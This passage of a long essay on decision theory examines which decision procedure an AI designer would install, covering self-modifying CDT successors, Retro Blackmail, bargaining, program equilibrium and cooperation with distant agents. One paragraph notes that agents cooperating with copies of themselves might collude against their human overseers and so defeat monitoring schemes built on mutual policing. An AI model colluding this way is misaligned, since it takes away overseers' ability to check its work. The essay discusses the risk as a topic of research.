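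An agent that can rewrite itself is in the same position as a designer, because rewriting itself amounts to starting a new program and switching off the old one. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, imagines a CDT agent that gains this ability at 7am. Omega will predict its behaviour at 9am. If Omega relies on a scan of the agent from 8am, the agent wants its later self to one-box, because rewriting itself at 7am affects what the scan will find. If the scan is from 6am, it wants its later self to two-box. Omega's prediction is equally accurate in both cases, because it can work out from the 6am scan that the agent will rewrite itself at 7am, and how. The agent chooses differently because it believes at 7am that it can influence only the later scan.

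The rewritten agent likewise cooperates with a clone made after 7am and defects against one made before. The earlier clone also gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am and does so in the same way, so the two defect against each other.

Soares and Fallenstein explain why a CDT agent wants to fix its later choices like this. In their earlier example of the programmer, CDT favours cooperative code before an agent is copied and defection afterwards, and the same is true for an agent that can rewrite itself at both times. The agent's preferences stay the same, but after the copying it works out what its choices can affect from a later point in time. Before the copying, the agent foresees this shift and wants to prevent it, so it builds a successor that will always choose what was best as judged from before the copying.

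The successor is updateless about much of what it learns after its creation. It would pay in counterfactual mugging if Omega predicted it by reading its code, even if Omega had tossed the coin before the designer started work. The designer doesn't know how the coin landed, and code that pays has an expected value of $4,950.

### What the successor does about twins and friends

Arbital describes the successor as an agent that follows CDT for correlations formed before 7am and logical decision theory (its name for the family that includes FDT and UDT) for correlations formed later. Two researchers have disagreed about what this means in practice. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the work on UDT and FDT was done, gave the example of a group of voters who all do better if they coordinate, one of whom adopted the successor's rule when she turned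 20. According to Bensinger, she will coordinate with her friends to the extent that their thinking converged in the summer after that birthday, but she will ignore similarities from the summer before or from growing up with the same teachers.

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, doubted that she would take either kind of similarity into account, because changing herself would not change her friends. Similarly, a CDT follower with a twin would not turn herself into a cooperator, because that would cause her to cooperate without causing the twin to. Bensinger agreed about a twin who had already been copied, but pointed out that a twin copied after the change would inherit it, so changing now would cause that future twin to cooperate.

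Their claims about twins follow from the formula, because the code affects a later twin's behaviour but not an earlier twin's.

The voters are a harder case, because a correlation can form after the change without being an effect of it. Suppose the friends all read the same book that summer and it shaped their votes. Their votes are now correlated, but her rule didn't influence theirs, and the successor would ignore the correlation, as Garfinkel expects. If her friends instead learned her rule and voted accordingly, or adopted it from her, then her change helped cause their votes and Bensinger is right. Arbital's 7am cutoff therefore includes too many of the correlations that form later. Arbital's shorter entry, *Son of CDT*, more accurately describes the successor as acting as if it controlled only things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its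 creation.

### Cohen's argument

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argues that a designer can run a CDT agent and let it work out the successor's policy, so the designer doesn't have to.

Cohen starts with a designer writing code that selects each action based on the history of earlier actions and observations. If the choice of code can affect the world only through the actions the code selects, then the designer does best, for a utility function they know how to write down, by making the agent a causal decision theorist. This is because causal decision theory selects actions by their effects.

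Sjölander proves a formal counterpart of this step, taking CDT to mean choosing the act with the best average effect in the population. If 60% of people are better off smoking and 40% are not, everyone smokes. The proof assumes that the beliefs each agent relies on are correct, and that a decision theory affects utility only through the act it prescribes. Under these assumptions, imposing CDT on a population does at least as well as imposing any other theory, such as EDT, that has everyone do the same thing. Sjölander's own "personal decision theory", in which each agent estimates the effects on itself, does better still and is closer to what Cohen has in mind for a single agent. The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor responds to the agent's decision theory. It would also fail if a theory made its followers so introspective that they became unhappy.

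If code does have other effects, Cohen holds that there is no general answer to which code is best. The answer then depends on who will read the code, who will copy it and what they reward or punish. For example, someone might have a vendetta against a particular kind of program, and a good design would have to allow for that.

A CDT agent can consider these details too. If it concludes that another program would turn the same hardware and energy into more expected utility, it will shut itself down and run that program instead. Cohen calls this program Son-of-CDT and does not expect it to have a simple formula. It could be almost any program. For example, if the world heavily rewarded programs that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, a CDT agent would write one. In problems where only the agent's behaviour matters to others, Cohen's definition gives the successor that Arbital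 describes.

The argument assumes that the CDT agent has the right goals, accurate beliefs and enough time to find a better program. Timing matters most, because someone may read or copy the agent after the designer switches it on and before it installs a successor. The agent cannot influence what such a reader finds, but the designer could have, so a designer who expects early readers has a purely causal reason to write the successor's policy into the first version. Cohen makes an exception for this period, which he expects to be short, but a copy taken during it can cause trouble much later.

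### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised Retro Blackmail to show this. It changes the earlier virus case in two ways. The researcher has a copy of the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself after the researcher gets that copy but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and allows for it when predicting what the agent will do. As before, the virus would cost each side $150 million, and the agent could stop it by paying $100 million.

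The agent is considering a patch that would make it refuse to pay.

| | Researcher expects refusal | Researcher expects payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | no loss | loses $150 million |
| Agent leaves it off | no loss | loses $100 million |

A CDT agent compares the two rows within each column, because the researcher's expectation comes from the original code, which the agent can no longer change. If the researcher expects refusal, the patch makes no difference, and if the researcher expects payment, the patch costs another $50 million. So the agent does not install the patch. But the researcher is a perfect predictor, so an agent that would install the patch loses nothing, while an agent that would not install it loses $100 million.

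According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that is certain the researcher expects payment would spend up to $49 million to avoid being patched. More warning wouldn't help, because even if the agent could install the patch before the researcher got hold of the original code, the patch wouldn't change that code. Any successor the agent builds has the same weakness, because it inherits the agent's view of what it can affect.

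A causal designer can answer this objection because whoever writes the original code can still affect what a thief will find in it. As in the simpler blackmail case, a designer who follows CDT will therefore write an agent that refuses blackmail. The designer doesn't have to foresee this particular threat if the agent follows whichever policy had the best causal effects when the designer wrote the first version. Retro Blackmail is therefore a serious objection to Cohen's recommendation to start with a plain CDT agent and let it improve itself, but not to using CDT to choose the first version, unless someone has already predicted what the designer will write.

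The agent might also install the patch itself if it isn't sure that it is the real agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, generalise the idea that a chooser in Newcomb's problem may be inside the predictor's simulation. Suppose that the researcher makes the prediction by running the original code, and that an agent considering the patch assigns a probability of 0.5 to being in that run and cares about the real agent's money. If it is in the simulation, installing the patch causes the researcher to hold back, which saves the real agent at least $100 million. If it is the real agent, the patch costs at most $50 million. The patch therefore has an expected value of at least $25 million, and CDT recommends installing it.

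Cooper and colleagues look for such beliefs in Newcomb-like problems generally. One of their methods doesn't model the world as running simulations of the agent. They prove that, under certain conditions, the policies CDT then recommends include the one that was best in advance, though they may also include worse ones. For example, the agent in Retro Blackmail might think there is only a 30% chance that it is in the simulation. If it expects its counterpart not to install the patch, it compares an expected saving of $30 million with an expected cost of $35 million and doesn't install it either. If it expects its counterpart to install the patch, it does the same. Both patterns are stable, but the blackmail is prevented only when both install the patch.

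### Holding out for $9.99

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A CDT responder accepts a single cent, because refusing would only lose that cent. A CDT proposer facing someone who predictably refuses anything below $9.99 offers $9.99 and keeps one cent. Arbital concludes that when each side knows the other's code, an agent that follows logical decision theory will take nearly all the money from a CDT agent, whichever role it plays.

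In a 2018 exchange with Cohen, Yudkowsky argued that the successor does no better. The opponent can adopt a policy of refusing less than $9.99 from the CDT agent or any successor it builds. The CDT agent predicts this policy but sees no way to influence it, so it builds a successor that offers $9.99, because keeping a cent is better than getting nothing.

Cohen asks how the opponent would decide which agents count as the CDT agent's offspring. If every agent created after the first causal decision theorist counts, the opponent has to exploit everyone, because human causal decision theorists already exist. If only later agents with similar goals count, nobody can now build an agent with human-like goals that avoids exploitation. If offspring are the agents that a causal decision theorist made on purpose, and the agents that those agents made on purpose, the opponent will exploit almost any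 AI system, since at least one of its designers or their ancestors was probably a causal decision theorist. Cohen also invokes the fairness condition that defenders of FDT impose on decision problems, which requires that agents be treated according to their behaviour alone. The opponent violates this condition if it treats two agents differently because of their origins.

Yudkowsky answered that the issue is the successor's algorithm, not its ancestry. CDT agents tend to converge on that particular algorithm, he argued, and opponents can exploit it as easily as they exploit CDT. Cohen was not persuaded, arguing that if the CDT agent could build any agent that the opponent would treat fairly, it would do so.

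To decide between them, we have to know when the opponent fixes its demand, and on what basis. Suppose first that it reads the finished code and then decides what to ask for. A causal designer can install a tough bargainer in advance, and Arbital suggests a rule for one. The agent accepts any offer of at least $5, which it considers fair, and accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01

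The agent accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer can expect $4.98. It accepts an offer of one cent just under half the time, which gives the proposer an expected $4.97 or so. A proposer that has read the code has a reason to offer a fair split, since it gains nothing by offering less than $5. The designer can give the agent a matching rule for its own proposals. The code causes the better offers, so CDT is enough to justify installing it.

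Now suppose the opponent settled its demand before the designer wrote any code. It knew how causal designers think, and it committed to refusing less than $9.99 whatever code they wrote. Yudkowsky is then right that a causal designer will settle for one cent. As in Retro Blackmail, the code is written too late to influence the demand.

The opponent takes a risk by making the commitment, since it gets nothing if the designer refuses to give in. Abandoning CDT doesn't solve the bargaining problem either. When two followers of logical decision theory meet, each would like to hold to its demand whatever the other does, and if both do so, they both get nothing. According to Arbital, no one has derived a solution from first principles.

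Cohen also thinks the threat will probably never arise, because a CDT agent that is the first very powerful AI system would have time to replace itself and could prevent dangerous rivals from appearing. He put the chance that an aligned, superintelligent CDT agent would secure humanity's survival above 99%. Another participant in the exchange added that the successor could conceal where it came from. Yudkowsky accepted that a CDT agent might be good enough for a first system with a limited task. It would have to reason only about things close to it in space, time and probability, fall short of superintelligence across all domains, and be unable to modify itself freely.

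### Whether the rule is arbitrary

Critics find the successor's rule ugly even where the successor performs well. Arbital compares it to a theory of knowledge that recommends ordinary evidence on every topic, except that we should believe whatever Fred from accounting says about himself. The moment of creation looks like a similar exception, and the successor passes it on to any agents it builds. They too check whether Omega's knowledge of them came from before or after the original CDT agent wrote its first code. Arbital presents logical decision theory as simpler because it needs only one account of rational choice, while a causal decision theorist needs a second account to describe the odd algorithm that a rational agent would force on its later self.

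But the successor's formula is no longer than UDT's. It looks complicated only when someone lists the cases, because some predictions depend on the code and others don't. Arbital also concedes that simplicity proves little, since a theory that always picks the alphabetically first option is very simple and may even pick itself. Garfinkel doesn't consider the elegance of a recommended procedure very relevant to whether the criterion behind it is correct.

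The complications create practical problems for a designer. The agent has to find out how each predictor got its information, and it may respond differently to predictors with identical, correct beliefs. That gives a blackmailer a reason to lie about its source. If the successor would pay someone who relied only on a scan of its parent, a blackmailer who has read the successor's own code can claim to have seen only the scan. A careful designer would have the agent demand proof, which makes the code longer and harder to check. A policy of refusing all blackmail would be easier to write and easier for blackmailers to verify.

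### Whether today's designers are already predicted

The successor's weaknesses matter to a human designer only if someone has already predicted the designer's choice, or if that choice is correlated with something it cannot affect. Cohen doesn't believe that people building AI today face either situation.

This seems right for most practical purposes. No one has a scan of an AI company's staff. Customers, rivals and criminals who want to know how a system will behave can usually wait and examine the system, which tells them more than anything they could learn about its makers. The designer's choice then affects what they find.

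Some people act on a forecast of an AI's behaviour before the AI is finished. A rival company, for example, may commit to a strategy based on a developer's published plans and earlier models. Such a forecast is much less reliable than Omega's, but it could still matter to a designer who counts correlations, since EDT favours one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. A causal designer facing such a forecast will install two-boxing however accurate it is.

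But an agent often won't be able to tell whether a predictor read its code or relied on an earlier forecast, so the designer has to install one response for both cases. The calculation from the start of this section then applies, with q as the proportion of predictors who read the finished code. If q is more than about one in a thousand, a causal designer installs one-boxing. So the designer may build the agent that FDT recommends, for purely causal reasons, even if most of the predictions were made too early for the design to influence them.

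The designer is in a worse position if it is itself an AI system, because outsiders may already have its code and be able to run it to see what it would build. A CDT agent that a company asks to write the next agent is in the same position as the agent in Retro Blackmail, whereas people who write the policy themselves can still affect what anyone will later read.

One of Cohen's critics objected that everyone is born into a correlation with other agents that predates any AI project. The critic argued that if the universe is large enough, distant agents who reason as we do face similar choices, which puts us all in a vast prisoner's dilemma. Neither a CDT agent nor its successors would ever cooperate in it, and the critic thought that most of the value we could create might depend on cooperating. Cohen replied that nothing we do affects places we have no causal contact with, and asked which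 axioms of mathematics the critic hoped to change. The critic answered that logical counterfactuals don't require changing mathematics, and that causal counterfactuals are fictions too, since physics doesn't allow an agent to do anything other than what it does. A designer can ignore these distant agents if Cohen is right, but if the critic is right, choosing the AI's code is itself a choice to cooperate with them or defect.

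## The case for a designer who also counts correlations

A designer who follows EDT asks what they should expect if they learn that they installed a particular piece of code. They count the code's effects, just as a causal designer does. But if other designers reason in much the same way, installing some code is also evidence about what those designers install. The distant agents that Cohen and his critic argued about are an extreme case, and a rival company is a more ordinary one.

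Suppose two developers each write an agent for a single prisoner's dilemma against the other's agent. Neither developer can read the other's code, and neither can the agents. Each developer wants only a high payoff for their own agent:

| | Rival's agent cooperates | Rival's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Let r be the probability that the rival writes the same code as the developer, whichever code the developer writes. Cooperating code earns 3 if the rival's code matches and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 3r. Defecting code earns 1 if the rival's code matches and 5 otherwise, so its expected value is r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. An evidential developer therefore writes cooperating code if r is above 5/7, or about 71%. If r is 0.9, the expected value is 2.7 for cooperating code and 1.4 for defecting code.

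A causal developer uses a single probability q that the rival's agent cooperates, because nothing they write can change what that agent does. Cooperating code is worth 3q and defecting code 1 + 4q, so defection is better by 1 + q. The causal developer therefore installs defecting code even if certain that the rival thinks exactly as they do. Two causal developers get 1 each, while two evidential developers who both put r above 5/7 get 3 each.

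In Newcomb's problem and the blackmail case, a causal designer could get the better result by choosing the policy early enough. Choosing early doesn't help here, because the agents observe nothing, so a policy is just an act, and no one reads the code before acting. Designers who follow different theories therefore write different code in this case.

The evidential developer's case is strongest when the two developers are the same AI model, running deterministically on the same instructions. Both runs must then produce the same code, so the only possible payoffs are 3 if the code cooperates and 1 if it defects. Causal decision theorists still favour defecting code, for the same reason they favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

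### Correlated programs and correlated designers

The probability r concerns what the developers choose, and a correlation between their programs is not enough. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* shows this with another pair of designers. Alice and Bob each deploy an agent for a game in which each agent can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each designer can deploy either a program that always defects or an updateless program that chooses by its designer's prior. Two updateless programs would almost certainly make the same choice. But Alice doesn't regard her own choice of program as evidence about Bob's, and she thinks he is equally likely to deploy either one.

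The updateless program would cooperate, because it treats its choice as evidence about its counterpart's. If Alice deploys it, she can expect $4: a 50% chance of $10, minus the $1 it pays. If she deploys the defector, she keeps the $1 and has the same chance of $10, so she can expect $5. Alice, who follows EDT, therefore deploys the defector.

An evidential designer won't necessarily install EDT or UDT. Finnveden argues that the agent such a designer builds should benefit those with whom the designer was correlated when choosing the code, and ignore correlations that only the new agent has. This conclusion assumes that no one predicts or observes anyone else's choice. The agent a CDT designer would build also judges everything from the moment of its creation, but it counts only what its code influences.

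An evidential designer will investigate the correlation if the result might change the decision and the expected gain exceeds the effort. In the two-developer game, suppose a developer thinks r is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.55. The average is 0.75, so without more information cooperating code is worth 2.25 and defecting code is worth 2. A developer who can find out the true value will install cooperating code if r is 0.95, which is worth 2.85, and defecting code if r is 0.55, which is worth 2.8. These average 2.825, so the information is worth up to 0.575.

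Other information harms the developer. If they see the rival's finished code before writing their own, their choice is no longer evidence about what the rival wrote. Defecting then brings 5 instead of 3 if the rival's code cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects, so EDT recommends defecting either way. A developer who follows EDT and expects this temptation has a reason not to look, or to settle their own code beforehand.

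Agents may also disagree about how their choices are correlated. In another of Finnveden's cases, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice shifts the probability of Bob's matching choice by 0.5 but tells her nothing about Carol's. Bob thinks the same about Carol, and Carol about Alice. If Alice pays Bob, that is evidence that Bob pays Carol, which earns Alice nothing. If she pays Carol, that is evidence that Bob pays Alice, so she expects 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents. Alice should therefore help the person who regards their own choice as evidence about hers. A designer who applies this principle has to estimate both the correlation and what others believe about it.

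### Programs that read each other

In one variant of the two-developer game, the only change is that each program can read the other's source code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. A developer can therefore submit a program that compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise.

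If both developers submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects and the developer who switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, because neither developer can gain by submitting a different program while the other keeps theirs. The game is played only once, and neither developer needs to care about the other or about reputation.

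CDT can now recommend conditional cooperation, because the developer's code affects what the other agent does. Against a copy of the matching program, submitting the matching program earns 3 and submitting one that always defects earns 1. Against any program that ignores what it reads, the two do equally well, since the matching program defects too. A causal developer who thinks the rival might submit the matching program therefore has a reason to submit it, unless they also expect programs that would punish it. An evidential developer has the same reason, and neither needs r to be above 5/7.

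However, if two developers have the same idea for a matching program but name a variable differently, their programs will defect against each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that can cooperate without the two texts matching. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Without the ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With it, one of the simulated programs eventually cooperates outright, and each program above it in the chain copies that move. If ε is 5%, the chain is about twenty runs long on average, and an agent that always defects earns only 1.2 against the program.

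Open code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither developer gains by changing only their own. Tennenholtz proves more generally that, for any number of players, every combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold them to is the outcome of some program equilibrium. This works because each program can contain instructions for punishing anyone who submits a different one. In the two-developer game, each developer can hold the other to 1, so in one equilibrium the first developer's agent always cooperates while the second's defects two thirds of the time, which gives the first developer 1 and the second about 4.3. Even when they can read each other's code, the developers still have to settle which equilibrium to aim for.

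A designer also won't always want agents to cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues note that several proposals for AI safety use agents to police one another, in the hope that mutual defection will keep them honest. Agents that cooperate with their copies might instead collude against their human overseers. The designer is outside the game and prefers the outcome that the players would most like to avoid.

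### Cooperation with distant agents

Correlation does not weaken with distance, so an evidential designer must consider distant agents as well as rival companies. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) builds on Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", which means cooperating with sufficiently similar players because they will probably do likewise. It argues that the universe is probably so large that it contains many civilisations we can never reach, some of whose members reason as we do. If we give weight to their values when we act, that is evidence that they give weight to ours.

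Oesterheld argues that everyone who cooperates in this way should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of all their utility functions, and that we can obtain at least weak evidence about what distant agents value. His general practical advice is to promote cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and to make sure that our descendants, who will be better at working out the details, take part. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats the compromise as a bargaining problem in which the parties are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. These parties can't inspect each other, unlike the two programs in Tennenholtz's game.

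Such cooperation might matter even to someone who isn't convinced of EDT. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist should usually act on EDT even if they think CDT is considerably more likely to be right. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The small box holds one dose, and the large box holds ten if a very reliable predictor expected the chooser to leave the small one. If we treat the predictor as perfect, EDT favours taking only the large box by nine lives, and CDT favours taking both boxes by one.

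A chooser can hedge between EDT and CDT by multiplying the number of lives at stake under each theory by their confidence in it. For a chooser who hedges this way and is alone in the universe, EDT favours one-boxing by nine lives and CDT favours two-boxing by one, so they should one-box if their confidence in EDT is above 10%. If a thousand distant choosers face the same problem and their decisions match the chooser's, EDT favours one-boxing by 9,009 lives. CDT still favours two-boxing by only one, because the chooser has no effect on the others. The chooser should then one-box if their confidence in EDT is above 1 in 9,010.

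The argument then depends on whether people should hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which the small box is known to be empty and the large one holds $1 million if the predictor expected the chooser to take only the large box. Under CDT, also taking the empty box makes no difference, but under EDT it costs $980,000 in expectation. Someone who is 90% confident in CDT should surely leave the empty box alone. In another case, the chooser of the cures can pay $5 for a book from the future that proves which theory is correct. Not buying it seems reckless with lives at stake, yet under either theory alone, the chooser should save the $5 and choose at once.

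These cases make it plausible that uncertainty about decision theory should affect the choice. They don't show that it should do so in proportion to the stakes however little confidence the chooser has in one of the theories, and MacAskill and colleagues state their premise only for theories between which one's confidence doesn't differ much. The wager also requires distant choosers to make the same choice as us more often than the opposite one. Someone with no idea which is more common has no reason to think that the extra stakes favour one-boxing. If the universe is infinite, it also isn't obvious how to compare two worlds that both contain infinitely many saved lives.

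The wager matters to a designer who cares about what happens far away but whose goals differ from those of the agents there. It is irrelevant to a developer who wants only their own agent's payoff, because that developer doesn't value what distant agents win. A developer who valued both agents' payoffs equally wouldn't need the wager, because they would install cooperation even under CDT. Cooperation raises the total from 5 to 6 if the rival's agent cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects.

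Cohen rejects this line of thought because he doesn't think our choices can change mathematics. In his view, choosing an AI's code determines which algorithm a machine runs, but not what any algorithm outputs. He would defect against a perfect twin, though he would rather be someone who didn't. He compares this to wishing to be a bad person if someone were going to destroy the world upon finding a good one. He suggests that perhaps 0.1% of AI safety resources should go to studying whether we can "change Math", and even that seems high to him.

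This objection is awkward for FDT, whose formula supposes that a fixed function returns something it does not return, but it has less force against EDT. An evidential designer who is still deliberating doesn't know which code they will choose, and asks only what else would probably be true given each choice. Learning which code they choose doesn't change any axioms, just as learning the result of a sum doesn't. Causal decision theorists can still object, as they do in every case of this kind, that good news is not a reason to act unless the act helps to bring it about.

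The proposal also has critics among people who take it seriously. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that it can guide humans or early AI systems, and sketches a model on which agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If that is right, compromise gains us little, because agents who share our values already promote them without it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of this research took place, does not currently count the subject among its priorities, according to its *Overview*.

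### Estimating the correlation

Even in the two-developer game, a basis for r is hard to find. A high rate of agreement isn't enough. If 95% of developers install defection out of habit, a developer who defects will usually match the rival, but that match isn't evidence of what the rival would have written if the developer had chosen cooperation.

It helps to split the probability. Let m be the probability that the rival's choice goes with the developer's, whichever way that is, and suppose that otherwise the rival chooses independently. How large m has to be before an evidential developer installs cooperation depends on what an independent rival does:

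| An independent rival | Cooperation is better if m is above |
|---|---|
| always defects | 1/3 |
| cooperates half the time | 3/7 |
| always cooperates | 1/2 |

The middle row is equivalent to the original threshold. If a developer's rival makes the same choice with probability 3/7 and otherwise tosses a coin, their code will match 5/7 of the time.

The correlation between designers who reason differently will often be below even the lowest figure. A developer who installs cooperation because of this calculation gains evidence about developers who would also make the calculation, but a rival who follows CDT will install defection regardless. So m can hardly exceed the probability that the rival counts correlations too, and if that probability is below a third, an evidential developer should defect. Even a rival who does count correlations will cooperate only if their own estimate of m is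 high enough, which depends on what they think the developer's estimate is. If each expects the other to find the correlation too weak, both defect, and neither sees any evidence that they were wrong.

Shared education or company culture does little by itself to raise m if a developer already knows which way those influences push them. That developer has already learned most of what their own choice could reveal about a rival with the same background. For the choice to reveal more, the step from inclination to decision must also be correlated between the two developers.

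Developers will find it hard to correct these estimates from experience. After the game, a developer learns what the rival wrote given the code the developer chose, but never what the rival would have written given the other choice. Two developers can therefore agree about every fact that either could check and still disagree about m. Finnveden distinguishes being unsure which algorithm the other side uses from being unsure what probabilities to assign even when both algorithms are known. A designer can reduce the first kind of uncertainty by investigating, but can't straightforwardly observe which conditional probabilities are right.

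AI designers look like the most promising case, since a company can run one model many times on the same design task and count how often two runs write the same kind of code. But independent runs can also agree often. If the model writes defecting code 90% of the time, two independent runs agree 82% of the time, well above 5/7, although someone who knows the 90% figure learns nothing about one run's choice from the other's. (Such a figure isn't stable, either. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* links a shift in the views of Kimi, a language model, to training on twin prisoner's dilemmas.) Before anyone has measured the model's tendency, each run is evidence about the rest, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Once the designer knows the tendency, only the correlation that comes from running the same computation remains, so an evidential designer who measures the tendency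 and updates on the result may lose the reason to cooperate.

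## The case for separating the best design from the rational act

Designers who use causal decision theory sometimes disagree with those who use evidential decision theory about which code to write, but both will sometimes install an agent that violates the designer's own theory. Many philosophers see nothing wrong with this, because they think "What should I build?" and "What should I do?" are separate questions, and that one theory can correctly give different answers to the two.

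Garfinkel points out that philosophers usually use "CDT" for a criterion of rational action, while AI researchers usually use it for a decision procedure. He is sympathetic to the criterion but doesn't think anyone should build AI systems that always follow the procedure, and he knows of no other supporter of CDT who thinks they should. He therefore doubts that the academic debate matters much to designers. Whichever criterion is correct, it will usually favour building an agent that takes one box.

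*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* compares the criterion to checkmate, the standard for winning at chess, and the procedure to the rules of thumb that good players follow, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill then extends CDT beyond acts. Under this "global CDT", the right act, character, rule or decision procedure is the one with the best expected effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though it is better to be a cooperator, because other people can often tell who is one. Some philosophers call such cases "rational irrationality". MacAskill objects that nothing in them is both rational and irrational, because the act of cooperating is irrational while the disposition that leads to it is rational.

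Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of AI agents, divides the subject into three in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. Action theory is the study of which act is best, assuming that the decision-maker affects the world only through its acts. Policy theory is the study of which policy is best when others may learn the policy itself, for example because Omega simulates the player. Agent theory is the study of which physical agent is best to build, and Wyeth adds in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* that this requires allowing for limits on computation. He places CDT in action theory and FDT in policy theory. EDT can go in either, depending on how one extends it to a series of choices. He therefore finds it silly to argue over whether CDT or EDT is better.

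On this division, the designer's question belongs to agent theory, and policy selection may not answer it. The restriction to fair problems assumes that the environment can see an agent's policy but not its program, and Wyeth asks why that should be so. He knows of no general solution to agent theory. The best thing to build might not be intelligent at all, such as a boat if a flood is coming. He advises someone building an AI to start from the assumptions of action theory and correct them where they fail.

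### Whether a good disposition makes its acts rational

People who reject the separation often argue that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition to have. They say it is best to be an agent that refuses blackmail, so refusing is rational even once the virus is out and refusing costs $50 million more than paying. Garfinkel states the criterion behind this argument, which is that an act is rational only if it would have been chosen by the procedure that would produce the most value over the agent's lifetime.

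In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against inferring that an act is rational from the fact that it was rational to acquire the disposition behind it. He used a story that draws on Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family anyway, since they could identify the robber's car. He swallows a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. He reels about the room, says he loves his children and begs the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee before the police arrive.

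Taking the drug was rational, but hardly anyone would say the same of the begging. So an act can be irrational even if it comes from a state that it was rational to bring about. But a defender of the argument can narrow it to decision procedures, since the drug doesn't give the man a way of making decisions. A policy selector that people knew to ignore threats would be just as safe while thinking clearly. Parfit's story therefore leaves open whether an act is rational when the best decision procedure chooses it.

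Another of Parfit's cases, now called Parfit's hitchhiker, tests this narrower claim. A man's car breaks down in the desert at night. The only other driver would take him home for a reward, which the man can pay only once he gets there. He can't lie convincingly, and he always does what is best for himself at the time, so the driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him and the reward is $1,000. Someone disposed to pay ends up $999,000 better off than someone who isn't, although paying brings him nothing once he is home. Yudkowsky and Soares would build a hitchhiker who pays, and so would a defender of the separation. But Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that paying is rational, while the defender concludes that it is rational to become someone who pays and then irrational to pay.

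In Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle, the reward depends only on intending an act, not on performing it. A billionaire offers $1 million to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the winner gets the money in the morning and is then free not to drink. The rules exclude hypnosis, side bets and anything else that would force the winner to drink.

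By the afternoon, drinking the toxin would only make someone ill. Anyone who foresees this can't sincerely intend to drink it, and Kavka concluded that we can't form an intention just because having it would pay. We need a reason to do the act itself. Under Gauthier's later rule, though, drinking is rational, because a winner who drinks is still better off than if they had never made the plan.

A designer can build the intention to drink the toxin into the agent. If the illness is as bad as losing $10,000, an agent that intends to drink and does so earns $990,000, while one that never forms the intention earns nothing. The designer would prefer an agent that forms the intention and then drops it before drinking, but a scanner that can read code will find the instruction to drop it. So the designer builds an agent that drinks, without having to claim that there is any reason to drink in the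 afternoon.

This separation depends on what the agent believes. An agent that considers drinking irrational, and does only what it considers rational, can't intend to drink. The designer therefore needs an agent that, unlike the designer, considers drinking rational, or one whose choices don't follow its views about rationality. This is easy to arrange in a short program but harder in a system that reasons about its own conduct and may revise it.

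### Changing the agent's values instead

Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, someone with a ruinous secret can make a blackmailer go away with a single payment of $1, and will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because the victim can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits that this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts.

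Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider which situations its dispositions will get it into. But he thinks the engineer can leave the decision theory alone and change what the agent wants. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins get one year in prison if they stay silent and five years if they confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose one twin cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, staying silent too reduces their total sentence from ten years to two, and if the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. CDT therefore recommends silence. Similarly, a blackmail victim with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay, and under CDT this is the rational choice.

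For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. This claim is more plausible for people than for software whose code others can read.

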